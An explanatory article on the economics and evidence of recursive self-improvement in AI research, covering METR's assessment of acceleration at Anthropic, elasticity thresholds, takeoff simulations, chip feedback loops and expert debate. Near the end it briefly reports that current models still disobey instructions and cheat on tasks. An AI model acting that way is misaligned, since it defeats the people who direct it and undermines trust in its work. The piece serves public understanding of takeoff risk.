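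By contrast, METR's tests gave Mythos Preview an 80 per cent time horizon of about three hours. Naam extrapolates a horizon of about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the figure from real research. This gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as a measure of research ability. The flat trend is harder to interpret, because researchers probably give better models harder tasks, which could keep the success rate on tasks of a given length the same even as the models improve.

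METR has also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of 4.4 per cent per improvement. METR estimates that a 1 per cent speed-up took people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. If that rate held throughout, the series took about 5,600 hours. METR let six AI models continue from a recent record with a budget of up to $10,000. AI agents have contributed little to the speedrun so far.

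*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot soon picks the apples within its reach, and people still have to pick the rest. A program that people have already improved many times has few easy improvements left, like a tree with few low apples. Progress speeds up whenever a better robot arrives, but it keeps speeding up only if each harvest leads to another robot with a longer reach.

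### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues try to estimate the strength of the whole loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stayed fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is that three elasticities, multiplied together, exceed one:

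return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

- **Return to research** is the returns ratio r. They set it at 1, because both the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research were roughly tripling every year.
- **Response of research effort to AI capability** is the percentage rise in effective research effort for each 1 per cent rise in capability. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate how high it would have to be.
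- **Response of capability to efficiency** is about 6.5. They get it from the relationship between training computation and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), assuming that better algorithms raise the index in the same way as more computation. On this estimate, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so the second elasticity is roughly the proportional rise in research effort per ECI point. If we call it ε, the condition becomes

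1 × ε × 6.5 > 1, or ε > 0.15.

Each extra ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

In the earlier models where AI does all the research, the second and third elasticities multiply to one, so the condition reduces to r > 1.

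Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual rise in productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Since this is below the 15 per cent threshold, they conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

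This calculation takes the 16 points from one model and the fourfold gain from another. It also relies on staff estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

Research effort also depends on more than people's productivity. If researchers account for a third of the cost of research, as one estimate for model training suggests, a fourfold gain in their productivity multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is less than 3 per cent per ECI point, so the loop would have to be about five times as strong to sustain itself.

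Naam reaches a similar conclusion, estimating that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. He accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing so too.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table applies the same formula to the other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with research inputs still growing threefold a year.

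| Estimate of yearly efficiency growth | Return to research | Required rise in effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (first phase of training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (first phase of training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (first phase of training) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all of training) | 2.10 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the estimate of 9 per cent would be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although the adjusted estimate of 3 per cent would not. But research inputs may also have grown more than threefold, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months.

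The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if the loop crossed the threshold, the acceleration might be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each use one unit of compute. Making one of them infinitely efficient would only halve the total compute used.

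Training computation can impose a similar limit. In their extreme example, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic quality and T is training computation. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the company has more computing power for training.

The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, because they are easy to test, while improving much more slowly at work that matters to the rest of the economy. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the money that better AI earns, which companies can spend on computers and data. That spending strengthens the feedback, though more slowly than better software does.

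### Anthropic's pace in 2026

The best evidence so far on whether AI has sped up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for about 11 weeks, including scores for unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. thezvi quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

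METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made as much progress in that year as it had in the previous two, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration.

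In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI the pace would have been about 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's earlier statement, in a system card (the safety document it publishes with a model), that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. But the top of METR's interval would put AI's contribution at slightly more than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

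The effect on algorithms alone may be larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training computation of four to five times a year. With their figure of 6.5, this growth adds about 10 ECI points a year, and a threefold rise in algorithmic efficiency adds another 7. If the total rose 1.9-fold, from 17 points to 32, while computation still contributed 10, then the contribution from algorithms rose from 7 points to 22. This suggests that algorithmic progress could have tripled in speed, assuming that the two indices behave alike and that Anthropic's growth in computation was typical.

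Such a speed-up isn't necessarily self-sustaining. Anthropic's computing power and staff were still growing, and a pace that doubles once and then stays constant needs far less feedback than one that keeps rising. Anthropic's system cards had earlier given estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7. These figures and the 1.9 are all estimates of the average acceleration, revised as new models came out, so they can't be read as the pace in three successive periods. The upward revisions suggest that the newest models are above the earlier trend, but the estimates are too uncertain to confirm this.

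According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The reported doubling meets Cunningham and colleagues' threshold only if the new model is at most about 4.5 ECI points better than Mythos 5. But a twelvefold gain in productivity is hard to reconcile with a 1.9-fold gain in pace unless people greatly overestimate their gains or other parts of research hold them back.

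METR's measurement could also overstate the acceleration, for two reasons that Chan and Huamani attribute to METR in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The faster progress may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic may have underestimated its earlier progress. The conclusion also depends on which models are counted, and thezvi concedes that without the unreleased ones, someone could argue that there was a single jump with the Mythos models and no lasting change in the rate.

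Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is "hard to say exactly how much".

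Other companies could publish less sensitive measures. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released a record of how its pretraining perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) had improved over time, and had asked other companies to do the same. Together with figures for training computation, such records would help show how fast algorithms are improving.

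The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas studied the cost of progress instead. According to Noahpinion's summary, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is compatible with METR's result, since a company can double its pace while getting less for each dollar. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

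## What simulations and expert surveys say about fast takeoff

People still did much of the research during the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. The table shows how the slope and the generation time would set the pace if AI did all the research. Each row starts with people at 100 and a first system at 110.

| Slope | Generation time | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
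| 0.9 | 1 month | 172 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 2 years | 100 | 141 | 165 |
| 1.5 | 1 month | 2,675 | over 10²² | over 10⁴³ |
| 1.5 | 2 years | 100 | 232 | 1,233 |

With a slope of 0.9 and monthly generations, capability jumps suddenly but levels off at twice the human starting point of 100. With a slope of 0.99, it would reach about 214 after a year and 800 after ten years.

With a slope of 1.5 and two-year generations, capability grows without a ceiling but starts slowly. After four years it reaches 125, compared with 119 for a slope of 0.9, and someone with only a rough measure of capability might not be able to tell the two apart. After 30 years, capability is about 8,800 with a slope of 1.5 and 179 with a slope of 0.9.

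### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In a 2025 simulation for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate how many years of AI progress would fit into one year if AI took over the research and only software improved. They think there is about a 60 per cent chance that this would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

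A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, which includes the contribution of additional computing power. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), effective training compute has been doubling about every three months. At that rate, three years of progress is 12 doublings, or about 4,000-fold, and ten years is 40 doublings, or about a trillionfold.

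The simulation by Forethought has four main inputs:

- how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research
- the returns ratio r, with a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6
- how far software can improve before it reaches its effective limits
- how much researchers lose by working in parallel, which corresponds to λ in the growth law.

Davidson and Houlden run the model many times with randomly drawn inputs, so their percentages depend on the ranges they chose. A simpler calculation with the growth law shows roughly how the inputs interact. For the table, we set λ at 0.5, let software improve a trillionfold before it hits a limit, and ignore the time needed to train models. The entries are years of progress in the first year after AI takes over.

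| r | First doubling takes 2 months | First doubling takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 10 (the limit) |
| 3.6 | 10 (the limit) | 10 (the limit) |

In this calculation, r affects the result most. Varying it across its range changes the first year's progress from about one year's worth to everything software can provide. The initial speed also matters a lot, especially when r is just above one, and so does λ. If λ were 1 instead of 0.5, software would reach its limit within ten months, given an r of 1.2 and a first doubling that takes one month.

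When r is exactly one, the pace doesn't increase after the initial jump, but if the first doubling takes one month, three years of progress still happen in one year. Because this much compression doesn't require acceleration, Davidson and Houlden can give it a 60 per cent probability without contradicting Forethought's estimate of about 50 per cent that software alone would sustain acceleration.

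The distance to the limits matters little when r is low, because software doesn't get near them in a year. When r is high, that distance determines the outcome. If software could improve only a millionfold, every 10 in the table would become a 5.

This is also the input with the weakest evidence. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought assumes that developers will need about 10²⁹ operations to train the first AI as good as the best people. A human brain learns with about 10²⁴, so software could improve 100,000-fold by matching the brain's efficiency. Forethought then assumes a further ten-millionfold improvement beyond the brain, for a trillionfold in total, "with very wide uncertainty".

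For the simulation in the Forethought paper, one author interviewed various people about how software might surpass the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then had others review the results. Replying to a reader, the author agreed that the real uncertainty is far wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. It would presumably also put more on small ones if the range widened in both directions.

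The practical effect of such multiples is hard to judge. The Forethought paper reports an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a millionfold gain in efficiency could do. A company might go from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, to 30 million that think 120 times as fast. Each would also outperform the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. The extra copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, and the remaining factor of 250 goes into making each AI more capable. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

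In an earlier model, Davidson estimated the time from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80 per cent interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. At the time, he thought there was about a 65 per cent chance that software alone would produce accelerating progress, but his median guess was that it would stop after a hundredfold to thousandfold gain, or about two years of progress at the recent rate.

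### Chips and chip factories

If software improvements alone don't sustain acceleration, AI could still improve the hardware. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better software, designs better chips, or (with robots) builds more chips. The table gives rough estimates of the chance that progress would accelerate if each loop ran by itself, without interference from regulation or conflict.

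| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | many months to refit factories and print chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵ |

The loops can accelerate progress together even when each is too weak to do so alone. Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chip technology. If research labour doubles in both fields, software efficiency eventually rises by 0.7 doublings and chip performance by 0.6. The same number of chips can then supply 1.3 doublings more AI labour, which is more than the initial doubling, so progress accelerates. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together and about 90 per cent for all three loops.

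The chip production loop has the best odds because it depends least on new ideas. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, the return is one, and any improvement in the robots pushes it higher. Scarce materials could lower the return, although Forethought thinks innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The figure of 10⁵ for chip production assumes energy captured on Earth. Capturing all the sun's output would multiply it by a billion.

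In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, better software and chip design aren't enough to cause an explosion on their own, and progress at first runs at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 because new factories take years to build. It eventually becomes extremely fast, with doubling times of months or less. The slope is high, but each generation takes a long time. In the "bumpy" scenario, a rapid software explosion slows after about a thousandfold gain, and hardware improvements later bring slower growth. After the slowdown, people might wrongly believe for years that the explosion was over.

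Forethought puts the theoretical maximum pace at about 100 times the recent one, or a doubling of effective compute every day or so. This figure compares future progress with today's, so it can't be compared directly with the millionfold research speedup that AI eventually reaches in a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures. The AI Futures figure is a "progress multiplier", which compares progress with AI to the progress people would make if AI were banned from research at that moment.

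Diminishing returns make these two measures diverge. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and software has improved 10,000-fold. People working alone would then make percentage gains only 1/10,000 as fast as they do now, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. A pace of 100 times today's would therefore be a multiplier of one million. The multiplier can keep rising even while progress slows, so a forecast that uses the multiplier isn't evidence about r.

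### The case for a slow takeoff

In an online essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, a software engineer argued against expecting an intelligence explosion, though he didn't claim that one was impossible. In his example, ten million copies of an AI with an IQ of 180 design one at 190, whose copies design one at 195, and the sequence converges on 200. Each gain is half the last, so the slope is one half. He says that whether AI research works like this is an empirical question.

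He begins with a manufacturer that reinvests its profits in research until it takes over the world, which no real company has managed. If a company with annual costs of $10 million spends $5 million on a process that is 3 per cent more efficient, it saves $300,000 a year and needs over 16 years to recover the money. But that is still a return of 6 per cent a year. If the company could keep reinvesting the savings at that rate, they would double about every 12 years. The example fits a slow feedback loop at least as well as one that levels off.

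His argument about AI research is stronger. Once AI can do every research task, the limit is the supply of computers. He estimates that a leading company could then run AI equivalent to a million people, compared with the perhaps 10,000 who contribute to the best models, so the workforce would grow about a hundredfold.

He expects this to speed up research much less than a hundredfold. The new researchers would have to share the same computers for experiments. They would also run out of human-written training data just as AI passed human level, and the remaining improvements would be harder to find. Since AI wouldn't master all the tasks at once, the speedup would be spread over years. He could imagine several years in which progress doubles, or AI merely keeping up the existing pace, as extreme ultraviolet lithography did for Moore's law.

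The most direct reply came from someone then working at OpenAI, who imagined colleagues with an AI that matched them at everything and worked 100 times as fast. This person estimated that their research would go about ten times as fast, and faster still once AI surpassed them in quality. Both sides accept that limited computing power would reduce the gains from the extra labour, but they disagree about how much. Under the Cobb–Douglas assumption used earlier, with labour counting for a third of research input, a hundredfold increase in labour raises input 4.6-fold, which is between the two estimates.

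The OpenAI employee also doubted that training data would run out, because people can generate their own, as mathematicians do when they learn from one another's proofs. This argument is more convincing for mathematics than for fields without a reliable way to check an answer.

Other readers accepted that growth has to level off but thought the ceiling might be too high to prevent disaster. One wrote that a limit reached in 2200 is no consolation if AI can already wipe out humanity in 2045. Another argued that an AI with ordinary human ability in every field at once would be dangerous without improving itself much further. The essay's author replied that an AI might struggle to choose the relevant knowledge from so many fields, and that a single system might need far more capacity than a brain to master them all.

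The essay lists signs that would help settle the matter, including whether AI improves faster than research spending grows, how advanced AI's research is, and whether it still depends on human data. When the essay was written, AI was mainly doing routine coding, and Anthropic's figures show that it has since taken on much more. That removes one reason to expect a slow start, but it doesn't establish that the returns are high enough to sustain a takeoff.

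Ord's constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even without further acceleration. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he argues that AI would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than safety research, public deliberation and other work that reduces them. Larger jumps between models would leave society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. Gaps between competitors would also widen, because a company three months behind the leader would be behind by as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

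### What researchers expect

The best-known survey figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed machine learning researchers in 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute's *are we close to an intelligence explosion*, this was the largest survey of such researchers up to then, and 53 per cent of respondents thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50 per cent likely. In the scenario they were asked about, AI automates most research and development, and the resulting feedback makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

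The 53 per cent is a share of respondents, not a probability. The definition also requires faster progress in technology in general, which is a higher bar than faster AI research because new drugs take time to test and factories take time to build. But progress could become ten times as fast in a single jump when AI took over the work, even if r were below one and the pace then declined. A researcher could therefore agree that an explosion is likely without believing the slope is above one.

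In a separate set of interviews with 25 researchers, academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. The company researchers see more of the relevant evidence, but their employers benefit if investors expect rapid progress, so it isn't obvious whose judgement to prefer. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems that are best at research for internal use. If they are right, outsiders could miss the early part of a takeoff.

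Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. In its summary of the workshop, *When AI Builds AI*, CSET adds that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because people with different views make different assumptions about how AI research works. One example is the dispute over whether labour can replace computing power.

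### The joint paper of September 2026

Chan and colleagues published their paper on intelligence explosions in late September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who all won the Turing Award for work behind modern AI, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity. Davidson and his Forethought co-author Daniel Eth are also authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on Forethought's estimates.

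GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes a paper that defines an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. The summary says preliminary evidence suggests that feedback from automating AI research could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks. A few thousand people now work on research at the leading companies, and the summary predicts that automation will add the equivalent of millions more.

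Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) explains that the year and a half calculated for a tenfold speed-up begins only after full automation. The figure comes from only some of the available models.

The authors take several obstacles seriously: current models still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, data and computing power are scarce, and training a large model takes three months or more, as Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports. They think the explosion hasn't begun but that the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point. According to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*, they describe the evidence as mixed and in some cases indirect, and they don't treat an explosion as inevitable. The number of eminent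 signatories shows that the possibility deserves attention, but it doesn't provide a new measurement of r.

Several of their proposals would directly affect the speed of takeoff. GovAI lists a limit on how fast capabilities grow, the option to shut down high-stakes experiments, and international agreements that would let companies slow down without fear of falling behind. Companies would also have to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their models are improving. The authors recognise that governments could abuse such powers, and according to Exame, they warn that badly designed rules might let a government slow down every company except the one it favours.
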